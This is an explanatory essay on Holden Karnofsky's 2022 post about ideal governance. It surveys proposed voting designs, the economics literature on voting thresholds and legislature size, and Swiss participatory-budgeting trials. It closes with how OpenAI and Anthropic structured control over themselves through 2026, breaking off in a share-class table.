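# Karnofsky's "Ideal governance": how little is known about designing good institutions

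## The question Karnofsky asked in April 2022 and the designs he listed

Companies, charities and countries all have a governance system, meaning a constitution, charter or set of bylaws that says who makes decisions, how those people get their positions, what rules bind them and how the rules can change. Most founders copy a system already in wide use. In *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) used the term "ideal governance" for the question of which system to choose when starting from scratch, including designs unlike today's. He published the post on his blog, Cold Takes, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where it is dated 7 April 2022.

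Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He sat on the board of the AI company OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, which he joined as part of a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, to work on its safety policy (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and also chairs its board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

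### Who has the last word in common structures

In a standard corporation, shareholders hold final authority and elect a board of directors, with one vote per share. The board decides by majority and appoints a chief executive to run the company day to day. A standard nonprofit also has a board, but nobody has authority over it, so a bare majority of the directors can do almost anything. Karnofsky finds this strange because the directors are often a haphazard collection of donors, advisers and people the founders liked.

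No single body in the US federal government has final authority. The House, the Senate, the President and the Supreme Court share power and are chosen in different ways. All work under a Constitution that none of them can change alone. An amendment ordinarily needs approval from two-thirds of each house of Congress and then from three-quarters of the states.

Karnofsky pictures most systems as a funnel. The people at the wide end, whom the institution exists to serve, have the most legitimacy and give it the least attention. An executive at the narrow end gives it full attention and answers to someone else. A nonprofit's funnel is very short, since it is unclear who should fill the role that shareholders or voters normally would.

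These descriptions are deliberately simple. One reader of the post, who had sat on company and charity boards, replied that shareholder votes are often non-binding, that investors in private companies commonly hold vetoes, and that some nonprofits have members who act somewhat like shareholders. An institution's designers also make many smaller choices, such as how often and by what method people vote, how many representatives they elect, which decisions need a supermajority, and what goes into a document that is hard to amend.

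### What he claimed

Karnofsky wrote that he didn't "currently know of much literature" on designs outside this familiar range. He made an exception for social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, and especially for its work on voting methods, but he thought it covered only part of the subject. He asked readers to send him anything he had missed.

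Karnofsky was describing gaps in his own knowledge, which a good reading list could fill, and did not claim that nothing is known about institutions. He explicitly set aside comparisons between common systems, such as the American presidency and European parliaments, because he wanted options radically different from both.

He doesn't always keep to this boundary, though. Later in the post he says he is not aware of economics-style work on when a legislature should have one chamber, two or ten, or when amending a constitution should require a two-thirds vote, which are questions about quite ordinary institutions. This part of his claim is the easiest to check against existing research and the most likely to be wrong.

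### Designs outside common use

A founder can choose a governance system freely only once, because every later change has to go through the rules already in force. Karnofsky suspected that this is why institutions with a lot at stake rarely try anything unusual. He listed several designs he thought a founder who was free to choose should consider, but he did not argue that any of them would work better.

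Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot from the population they are to represent. In Karnofsky's extreme version, a lottery picks 1,000 Americans, who spend several months considering their choice of President, perhaps as a paid full-time job, and then vote on everybody's behalf. The lottery is meant to make the group resemble the country. Keeping the group small gives each member a reason to consider the choice carefully, because one vote in 1,000 might well matter, while one in 150 million almost never does. A random sample of that size will usually match the population to within about three percentage points, which is accurate enough for most purposes but not for a close race. If the country split 51 to 49, the sample would start out favoring the less popular candidate about a quarter of the time.

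Proportional decision-making is a response to majority rule, in which the winner takes all. If Congress is deciding how to spend $1 trillion, a coalition with 51% of the votes controls all of it. Karnofsky's alternative lets each representative direct an equal share, so a coalition with 20% of the votes would control $200 billion. A ban on an activity can't be divided as easily as money, and for cases like that he pointed to a lottery weighted by votes.

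Quadratic voting lets people cast more votes on the issues they care about most. Each person gets a budget of credits to spend across several issues, and casting n votes on one issue takes n² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, five take 25 and ten take 100. A voter with 100 credits can put ten votes on a single issue or five votes on each of four.

Because n votes cost n² credits, each vote costs more than the last (the nth costs 2n − 1). If a voter values winning at v credits and believes that each vote adds p to the chance of winning, n votes bring an expected gain of npv, and the voter does best by buying pv/2 of them. Someone who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes, which makes the number of votes what Karnofsky calls an "honest signal" of how much a person cares. At a flat price per vote, the same voter would buy either none or as many as the budget allowed. The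 argument assumes that voters have roughly the same p in mind. It also assumes that they act alone, because ten friends casting one vote each would pay 10 credits in total for votes that would cost one person 100.

The periodic reset, or jubilee, would make an organisation choose its constitution afresh every N years. The ten drafts with the most signatures go on a ballot, and the one with the most votes takes effect, provided it keeps the reset clause. A supermajority could prevent a given reset, and a larger one could remove the clause. Karnofsky left the numbers blank, but they could be, for example, 25 years, two-thirds to prevent a reset and four-fifths to remove the clause. Under his draft wording, one of the ten constitutions could win with barely more than a tenth of the vote. A real reset clause would need a better voting method, and social choice theory would help in choosing one.

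He put a few more ideas in a footnote. Futarchy would let prediction markets, in which people bet on future outcomes, control decisions directly. Liquid democracy lets voters transfer their votes to other voters, as shareholders already do through proxies. Soft term limits increase the share of the vote a politician needs for each new term, for example from 50% for the first to 55% for the second and 60% for the third.

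### Why he wanted an answer

Karnofsky's practical reason for asking was that he had talked with the heads of more than three organisations that were struggling to find a suitable structure. His example is an AI company that might end up with a normal commercial product or might change the world permanently. He considered four ways to set up such a company and was unhappy with all of them.

Under shareholder control, investors would make world-changing decisions, because by default they end up with most of the shares. Control by a nonprofit board excludes shareholders, which makes it hard to raise money, and the directors are often neither accountable to anyone nor engaged enough to act when they should. Under founder control, which is fairly common among technology companies, one or two people keep enough shares to stay in charge forever. Karnofsky thinks this amounts to a dictatorship.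 The fourth option is to set the company up like a government and offer everyone in the world a vote, through a system of representation with checks and balances. That seems a bad fit for a small company whose work few people know about or understand, and if the company plans to switch to this system later, someone has to work out how.

Karnofsky develops some of these objections much more than others. He rejects founder control in a sentence and admits that his discomfort with nonprofit boards is hard to put into words. He was also close to the problem. He names no AI company in the post, but the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, lists financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

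Karnofsky had mostly seen organisations take a common structure, make a few changes and hope to sort it out later. He thought this was the right course given how things stood, but it made him nervous because redesign gets harder as more stakeholders arrive. Each new investor or partner gains an interest in the existing rules, and changing them then requires the consent of people who may lose out. He wished he could send founders to an expert who knew all the options and could help them choose.

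His second reason is, by his own account, a long shot. The world has many governments but very few templates for them, and he suspects this is related to how little governments experiment with policy. His examples of policies that have barely been tried include land value taxation, charter cities and much more open immigration. New states will eventually appear, perhaps through space settlement or the collapse of existing states, but rarely, and by default he expects their constitutions to look much like present ones. If research existed by then, and experts agreed somewhat on which designs were worth trying, one new state might do something quite different and the rest of the world could learn from it.

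### The moral parliament and proportional chances voting

The remaining reason, which Karnofsky warned was a strange one, is philosophical. It concerns moral uncertainty, or how to act when torn between ethical theories that recommend different things. For example, someone might have to decide where to donate while 20% convinced that preventing human extinction matters overwhelmingly more than anything else, and 80% convinced of a more common-sense view that favours another cause.

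Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop an answer that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. The person should act as if an imaginary parliament were in charge, with delegates for each theory in proportion to the person's confidence in it, in this case 20 for preventing extinction and 80 for common sense. The main rival approach is to score every option under every theory, weight the scores by confidence, and pick the option with the highest total. But if the stakes are enormous under a theory the person hardly believes, its scores can outweigh all the others, and there is no agreed way to put different theories' scores on one scale. In the parliament, a theory's influence depends only on its number of delegates, so higher stakes don't increase it.

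Under ordinary majority rule, however, the 80 delegates would win every vote and could ignore the 20. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, the delegates negotiate, and can trade votes across motions, introduce new options or agree on a compromise. A lottery then picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

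Karnofsky illustrates the rule with a bill that 70 of 100 delegates support and 30 oppose. The bill has a 70% chance of passing. If ten opponents offer to switch sides in return for an amendment and the majority accepts, the amended bill has an 80% chance. Under majority rule, the 70 would gain nothing from those ten votes, because they would win anyway.

Under the lottery, the deal raises the bill's chance of passing from 0.7 to 0.8. Suppose the original bill is worth 1 to the majority and its defeat 0, and the amendment reduces the bill's value by c. The majority can expect 0.7 without the deal and 0.8 × (1 − c) with it, so it should accept if c is below one eighth. For the ten opponents, suppose defeat of the bill is worth 1, the original bill 0 and the amended bill b. They can expect 0.3 without the deal and 0.2 + 0.8b with it, so they gain if b is above one eighth. Both sides therefore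 gain from an amendment that reduces the bill's value to the majority by less than an eighth and gives the ten opponents more than an eighth of what they would get from defeating it.

Newberry and Ord apply the method to a woman called Kira who is ordering dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare counts, 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a flat prohibition on pork. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie, which she is 60% confident is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, at 50%. In the parliament, 60 delegates have reason to bargain hard against the pie and 10 against the clams, while nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord therefore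 expect the curry to win, though the example lacks the detail needed to prove it.

A lottery can also select an option that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, then choosing the option with the most votes. We can stipulate that imaginary delegates never find out, but Newberry and Ord concede that real legislators would, so a country or company that adopted the rule would have to hold the lottery and accept its result.

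Karnofsky worries that the losers of a draw could ask for the same vote again, or for a vote on something similar that would win back most of what they lost. A side with 30% support has a 30% chance in one draw, but a 66% chance of winning at least one draw in three and 83% in five. Reversible decisions would keep flipping, while a minority could win an irreversible one by forcing enough votes. The majority then has less reason to bargain for those ten extra votes, which weakens the justification for the rule. One commenter gave the extreme case of a delegate who keeps moving to become dictator forever. A delegate with one vote in a hundred who got a hundred such motions onto the floor would have about a 63% chance of winning at least one, if nobody else won first with the same motion. The commenter concluded that the constraints on the lottery matter more than the lottery does, which seems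 right. Another suggested leaving the agenda to a separate body or a fixed timetable, much as Kira's hunger determines when her parliament votes on dinner.

Karnofsky had found no sign of anyone else discussing proportional chances voting. A commenter pointed out that the rule is equivalent to drawing one ballot at random and letting it decide. If 70 of 100 ballots favor a bill, it has a 70% chance of passing either way. Philosophers had already discussed that procedure as lottery voting. Newberry and Ord acknowledge the equivalence in a footnote, where they call the older rule "Random Dictator" and say theirs differs because voters bargain beforehand. The commenter could not see why people facing a random ballot would not bargain too, and there is no obvious reason they wouldn't. This is a small reason for caution about Karnofsky's wider claim that little is known about designing good institutions,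 since he may have missed some literature because it goes by other names.

Karnofsky hoped that progress on ideal governance would help with moral uncertainty, because he thinks being torn between ethical views is much like citizens having to reach a decision together. Newberry and Ord see the same connection but count it against their proposal, the moral parliament. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect and none is accepted as the best, so specifying the moral parliament fully may be about as hard as "solving the problem of ideal governance".

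### The research he asked for

Karnofsky thought that ideal governance ought to be a field with its own experts, who might, among other things, collect ideas. He had come across quadratic voting, futarchy and proportional chances voting separately, and had seen no place where he could skim everything people had proposed. He was especially interested in ways to represent all voters while basing decisions on expertise and close attention, which most voters do not have.

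He also wanted theory in the style of economics, in which a researcher makes assumptions about who votes, what they know, how limited their reasoning is and what it means to serve their interests, then works out which structure gives the best outcome. He saw social choice theory as dealing with the last of those assumptions. He wanted the same approach applied to the number and size of chambers, to term limits, and to how hard a constitution should be to amend.

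The empirical work he had in mind was mostly qualitative. He wanted systematic reviews of unusual structures that companies have tried, and of smaller experiments at co-operatives, group houses and even lunch tables. He had helped write a constitution for a lunch table when he was 13. As he remembers it, near-dictatorial power rotated daily and a supermajority could veto the dictator. He wanted reports of which problems did and did not come up, and thought these would be more useful than statistics on how some feature of a board affects profits.

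Karnofsky expected this research to be tricky, because much of governance depends on what sort of people are in charge and the habits and expectations they share. Two organisations with identical bylaws can run quite differently, and informal influence can make an official structure work in ways its designers never intended. He still thought that formal rules can greatly affect how that informal influence works, for instance by stating in a constitution the principles each body is supposed to uphold.

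## What research already existed, and what trials have added

Karnofsky wondered whether changing a constitution should take a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or consensus, and said he knew of nobody who approached such questions as an economist would. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had done so sixty years earlier in *The Calculus of Consent*, where they worked out how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. The book helped to found constitutional economics.

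### Majority, two-thirds or consensus

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, take the position of one group member who can't predict which side of future votes he will be on. If only a few people have to agree, they will often do things that hurt him. This harm falls as the required number rises, and it reaches zero at unanimity because he can then veto anything. But the time and effort needed to reach agreement climb steeply near unanimity, where every member can hold out for most of the gains. The best rule for him is the one with the lowest total of harm, time and effort.

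Buchanan and Tullock give no figures, but a made-up example shows how the choice works. Let q be the share of members who must agree. Suppose the member expects to lose 60q² in reaching agreement and a(1 − q) from other people's decisions, where a is the loss he would expect if any one person could act for the group. His total expected loss is lowest when q equals a/120.

| Harm if anyone can act alone (a) | Total cost if half must agree | Total cost if two-thirds must agree | Total cost if all must agree |
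|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | **45** | 46.7 | 60 |
| 80 | 55 | **53.3** | 60 |
| 120 | 75 | 66.7 | **60** |

The more a decision could hurt someone, the larger the majority they will want it to require. A sensible constitution therefore has several thresholds. Buchanan and Tullock would require near-unanimity for decisions that take away property or other rights, and a lower threshold for most public services. They see nothing special about 51%. They think the effort of bargaining to unanimity might approach infinity in a large group, although a small group may reach full agreement fairly easily.

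The theory depends on members not knowing which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that it has little relevance where people can predict lasting coalitions and one coalition already has the upper hand. This seriously limits its use to a founder, because founders, investors and staff mostly know from the start what each of them will want. The theory's assumption that everybody consents to the constitution, which Buchanan and Tullock use to avoid the question of how to choose the rule for choosing rules, fits a company better than a country, because investors roughly do consent when they buy shares under a published charter. But no founder can measure *a*, so the theory helps a founder decide which decisions need a higher threshold, not how high to set it.

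Karnofsky also wanted to know when a legislature should have one chamber and when two. In *The Bicameral Legislature*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a second chamber is worth the extra trouble only if voters elect it on a substantially different basis from the first. Suppose a minority badly wants something that benefits only its own members. With one chamber, it needs just over half the voters in just over half the districts, or about a quarter of the electorate. If there is a second chamber whose districts cut evenly across those of the first, the minority needs a quarter of the electorate for each chamber. If those two quarters overlap only by chance, they share a sixteenth of the electorate, so the coalition must contain 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16, or 7/16, of all voters.

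A single chamber would need the agreement of seven-eighths of its members to give the same protection. That rule would also obstruct ordinary bills, on which most people are on one side and nobody cares unusually strongly, whereas two chambers barely slow those bills down. Buchanan and Tullock knew of no country whose chambers cut across each other so completely, so they could not check the result against experience.

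### Which rules survive a vote to change them

A founder's careful choice of voting threshold has little effect if the members soon vote to replace it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) works out when members would do so. In its model, a voting rule is the number of votes that a change needs. Each voter has some probability of favouring change on the next issue and wants to end up on the winning side. Barbera and Jackson call a rule "self-stable" if no alternative has enough support to replace it under the rule already in force.

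When all voters are equally likely to favour change, they all prefer simple majority rule. This holds even if each has only a 1% chance of favouring change, because whenever the group splits, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side.

A group whose members differ may never settle on a voting rule. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three have a one-half probability of supporting a change, the fourth has a probability of three eighths, and the fifth three sixteenths. The first three want a change to need two votes, the fourth wants three, and the fifth wants four. If the rule is three votes, the first three voters can lower it to two, but then the other two can raise it back to three. All five would abandon a rule of one vote or of five, and four of them would lower a rule of four.

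The common remedy is to make the voting rule harder to change than ordinary laws, but a two-thirds requirement isn't always high enough. Take 16 voters, of whom five almost never want change and 11 almost always do. If six people favour a change, they almost certainly all belong to the 11, so each of the 11 has a better than even chance of being one of them. The 11 would therefore prefer a threshold of six votes to the simple majority of nine, and at 69% of the group they have enough votes to lower it. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary business survives in every group if changing it requires unanimity. If changing it requires two-thirds, it survives as long as the voters' leanings are not too lopsided.

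California's voting rule for school bonds was a real case of instability. Bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000 they lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favour.

Barbera and Jackson say they aim to find out which constitutions last and make no claim about which are better. Even a terrible constitution would last if amending it required a unanimous vote. They also assume a fixed set of voters with one vote each, while a growing company keeps adding shareholders with unequal votes. That process made Karnofsky nervous about putting off a redesign.

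### How many representatives

Karnofsky asked when a country would want 15 senators, 100 or 500. Several formulas answer this question, with very different results. They can be compared for a country of 64 million people by setting any unknown constant to one.

The political scientist Rein Taagepera argued in 1972 that the number of representatives should be the cube root of the population, which gives 400 for a country of 64 million. According to *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* (Revel, Lin and Halpern, 2021), he wanted to minimise the time members spend talking to constituents and to one another. A later author found a flaw in the proof and argued that the same assumptions lead to the square root, or 8,000. *On the Optimal Number of Representatives* (Auriol and Gary-Bobo, 2012) also derives a square-root rule, from a model in which representatives are a random sample of citizens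 with preferences of their own. It compares this formula with the legislatures of 100 countries and concludes that the United States has too few representatives, while France and Italy have too many.

Revel and colleagues treat a legislature as a way to find the right answer to a yes-or-no question. They assume that someone can identify the citizens most likely to be right and seat only them. If competence is spread evenly from always wrong to always right, the best size is between about 17% and 50% of the population, which here means 11 to 32 million members. Extra members help even when they are less expert, because individual mistakes cancel out. But this model leaves out the cost of salaries and the time spent in meetings. In a similar model where legislators cost money, the best size can shrink to roughly the logarithm of the population, or about 18.

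The range from 18 to 32 million comes almost entirely from differences in what the models assume a legislature is for and what they leave out. *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* puts the size of real legislatures near the cube root of the population. *Maximal modularity and the optimal size of parliaments* (2020) finds that European ones grow somewhat faster, with the population to the power 0.44, and says there was still no sound way to work out the right size. So Karnofsky was wrong that nobody had tried to answer this question, but a founder who had read all the research on it would still not know how many seats to create.

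*On Robust Constitution Design* (Auriol and Gary-Bobo, 2001), a related paper about what a constitution should settle in advance, comes closer to a founder's problem. Auriol and Gary-Bobo assume that whoever carries out decisions is self-interested and will set anything the constitution leaves open to suit themselves. The drafters are impartial but know nothing about what future citizens will want. In the solution, randomly drawn representatives report how much each option is worth to them in money, taxes make it in their interest to report honestly, and a fixed formula turns the reports into a decision. This is a reason to write more into the founding document than a founder might like. However, the solution requires a lottery that nobody can rig and drafters with no stake in the result. A founder who plans to be chief executive has a stake, because the constitution is supposed to restrain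 the chief executive.

Drawing representatives at random is sortition, one of the designs on Karnofsky's list, although Auriol and Gary-Bobo treat it as a simplified picture of a perfect election. Lottery voting, the older equivalent of proportional chances voting, can also fill a legislature. *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984) describes a thought experiment in which voters cast ballots in local districts and officials draw one ballot from each district to decide who wins the seat. A party with 30% support in each of 435 districts, facing a single rival, would win about 130 seats this way, and only rarely fewer than 110 or more than 150, but it would win none under the usual count. Karnofsky's main worry about using such lotteries to pass bills was that losers would keep demanding another draw, which they can't do here because each district holds only one per election.

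### What trials have added

Karnofsky's claim that evidence was scarce is better supported. Pournaras (2025) writes in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that until recently nearly all the evidence on voting methods that aim at proportional results was theoretical. The trial Pournaras relies on most took place in the Swiss city of Aarau in 2023, a year after Karnofsky's post.

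Aarau tried a practical version of proportional decision-making. Giving everyone control of an equal share of a budget is easy when the money can be divided freely, but harder when it must fund projects with fixed prices, such as a playground. Under the Method of Equal Shares, each voter starts with an equal part of the budget on paper, and a project wins only if its supporters can jointly pay for it. Those supporters then have less left for other projects, so a majority can't win everything. Aarau had 50,000 Swiss francs and 1,703 voters, or about 29 francs each. Before any shares were spent, a project costing 10,000 francs would have needed at least 341 supporters.

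As a result, supporters of many projects fall a little short of the cost and their money goes unspent, which Karnofsky's one-line description doesn't bring out. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that the basic method spends only 45% of the budget on average in real city votes. Organisers therefore add a completion rule. In Aarau, they raised every voter's paper allowance a little at a time and reran the count until the winning projects used up most of the real money. A charter using this design would have to specify such a rule too, since more than half the budget can depend on it.

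Residents of Aarau proposed more than 161 ideas, and 33 went to the vote. Voters, who included immigrants and people as young as about 15, each spread ten points over at least three projects. Researchers surveyed 3,593 people before the vote and 808 afterwards. They also recounted the ballots under a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Pournaras, who took part in the research, reports that equal shares produced more winning projects, spread more evenly across the city, and that voters found it fairer even when their own choices lost.

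The recount is weaker evidence than it looks, because people knew which method would apply when they proposed projects and might have proposed and voted differently under another one. Only about 12% of eligible residents voted, and fewer than half that number answered the later survey. Those who answered may well have been the ones who liked the process.

The 2025 Kultur Komitee, another, more recent Swiss trial, had far fewer participants and far more money to allocate. Its 38 residents assessed 121 proposals and divided 378,901 francs among 43 of them. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes how they combined voting with discussion. Each resident had an equal budget for personal preferences, and groups of residents had further budgets for judging what each kind of project would do for the community. This is nearer to what Karnofsky wanted, a small group that pays close attention on behalf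 of a larger one. The trial shows that such a group can complete the task, but no second committee used another method, so nobody can tell whether this one chose better projects.

Both trials involved small grants that a city can award differently next year. They provide little evidence on how to appoint a chief executive or decide whether to release a dangerous product, which are choices that can't be split up and may be permanent.

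Other designs on Karnofsky's list have faced harder tests. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly of 99 people, selected at random to resemble the population, recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. Such an assembly can therefore take on a divisive question and be taken seriously, though Ireland might have reached the same result without it. Quadratic voting has had a milder trial. In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives gave each member 100 credits to show which spending bills mattered most to them. This was an advisory poll among colleagues, so it can't show how well the method would work among rivals who organise to exploit it.

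Older research on national constitutions is more directly relevant to founders. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on constitutions since 1789 and found that fewer than half last 20 years. Most would therefore end before a 25-year reset clause took effect. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, more detailed and drafted with wider participation. However, a constitution that lasts is not necessarily a good one, and a stable country may find it easier to keep a flexible constitution.

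The other concerns companies that foundations control. Danish foundations hold most of the votes in Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, while outside investors own many of the shares. This arrangement addresses one of Karnofsky's objections to nonprofit control, that it makes raising money hard. Steen Thomsen and other economists have found that such Danish companies replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. But their owners chose the structure, perhaps because the businesses were already suited to it, and a long record in ordinary business is weak evidence about how a foundation would act in an emergency.

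### A missing literature or a missing guide

Readers who replied to Karnofsky in 2022 mostly pointed him to other fields. One recommended Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on how communities manage common resources such as fisheries and forests. Another had learned most from the reports and podcasts of the Institute for Government, a British think tank. While looking into governance for AI companies, this reader had also found civil nuclear power very useful to study, because international bodies, national regulators and companies all work to prevent one very unlikely disaster. The same reader thought that people interested in governance pay far too much attention to voting, much as animal charities concentrate on pets, and neglect questions such as how to remove a corrupt leader or keep judges independent.

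That criticism applies to most of the research here. Voting thresholds, legislative chambers and ballots are easy to put into equations, and a city can test a new ballot in one season. But a better way of counting votes would do little to fix the inattentive nonprofit boards that Karnofsky complained about.

The reader who had sat on company and charity boards explained the shortage of experiments differently, saying that companies generally haven't tried unusual structures because "they aren't legally possible". This is too strong, given the Danish foundations, and another reader mentioned that Delaware created a new legal form, the public benefit corporation, in 2013. But founders have to start from what local law allows, and economists' models leave that out. The first reader also warned that a chair has far more influence than other directors, although each has one vote. Karnofsky had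 already granted this point about soft power, and it is a stronger objection to the models than to his argument.

Karnofsky had missed existing theoretical research, which was scattered among economics, law and political science under names a newcomer wouldn't think to search for. Much of it would have helped him identify which considerations matter, but not decide what to do. Evidence on how well different governance models work was lacking. One reader who had followed the subject for years knew of no research evaluating this, and had long meant to do some. The studies of foundation-owned companies are a partial exception and come closest to the review of unusual company structures that Karnofsky wanted. None of the other work compares the options open to a company whose product might change the world, and no reader named the expert he had hoped to send founders to.

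## How AI companies have arranged control over themselves, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide who should control a company whose product might change the world, a problem Karnofsky could not solve in 2022. OpenAI had put a nonprofit board in charge. Anthropic created a trust to choose most of its directors, and in 2026 it also gave its founders a majority of general shareholder votes. Karnofsky had objected to both nonprofit boards and founder control.

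### How a nonprofit came to control OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that relied on donations. Training large AI models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Microsoft became the largest investor but had no seat on that board and no vote on its members.

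Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI had chosen only its initial nonprofit form, not this arrangement, and that the nonprofit form then limited how it could change when it needed money. Karnofsky had feared that putting off a redesign would cause this kind of trouble.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

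On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. As directors of a nonprofit, they didn't need anyone else's approval.

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The directors had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for the one they chose. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly any employees.

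Karnofsky had returned to the subject of such boards in June 2022, when he was on four boards besides Open Philanthropy's. Writing about ideal governance had reminded him of his own odd experiences as a director. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, he attributes much of the oddness to directors having great power but little engagement, unclear duties and nobody to answer to. According to *How to structure a non profit board*, a collection of advice, he sees a board's main function narrowly, as a check on how others run the organisation.

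OpenAI's board fits this description only in part. Nobody could vote the directors out, and former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, which is a danger for any part-time board that depends on the chief executive for information. But the directors were engaged enough to use their main power and fire him. The firing failed because the staff and investors had more leverage than the board did. One reader of *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* had objected that a board is not the only check on a chief executive, since large funders have enormous power at small organisations. Events at OpenAI support that objection, as well as Karnofsky's own earlier warning about informal influence.

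Fried argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman is still there, while the directors who cared most about safety have gone, along with leading researchers who shared that concern. He and Idan Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever had agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the Israeli licence, and the boycotts and divestments that followed helped cut Unilever's market value by more than $20 billion. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

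The comparison is less convincing if the OpenAI directors did not dismiss the chief executive over safety. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, prompted the dismissal, although Gioino cites reports that safety played some part. Either way, the episode is weak evidence about whether a board could stop the release of a dangerous model, because staff who defend a popular chief executive might still accept a delay to one product.

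### Who controls OpenAI now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Its stake also makes the Foundation more like the Danish foundations that control companies such as Novo Nordisk, because it loses money when other shareholders do.

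However, nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so if they needed to dismiss the company's directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. The few exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation in September 2026 and is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

Kolter's committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. This gives the Foundation an option short of dismissing the chief executive, which might have helped the board in 2023. But the committee has to overrule a decision already made, because an internal group only recommends safeguards, and Altman or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

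Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks these terms protect the public better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. She worries that directors who serve on both boards will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried objects that investors still have no way to restrain the Foundation. He doesn't expect the present directors, whom he says Altman selected, to do anything drastic, but he thinks a structure has to work with their successors too. He also would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen any of the 2025 terms that got in the way of selling shares to the public.

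### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and could choose their new company's structure from the start. They made it a public benefit corporation, but shareholders could still have replaced any director who put the public first. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the remedy, an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company who would eventually choose most of its board.

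Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. This one serves a purpose and has no such beneficiaries, so the trust agreement allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, to enforce it.

The founders helped to select the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as the directors of many nonprofits do. In October 2026 four of the five seats were filled:

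- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power from a special class of stock, Class T, which it cannot sell and which pays it nothing. The stock lets it elect and remove certain directors. The trust also receives advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so its directors have a chance to oppose them. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money.

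The board later grew to seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes how the seats were divided just before the listing. Common shareholders elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Investors with preferred shares elected one, and the trust had the other four seats. One of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October.

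The trust lost its majority because of that vacancy. Its three directors on the six-member board could at best tie a vote that the other three opposed. The other three included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the charter let him break ties. Those three could therefore win any vote on which they agreed, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have regained its majority at any time by filling the seat.

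### The share classes in the 2026 filing

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, with five classes of stock that separate votes from money.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders for their own stakes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
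| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
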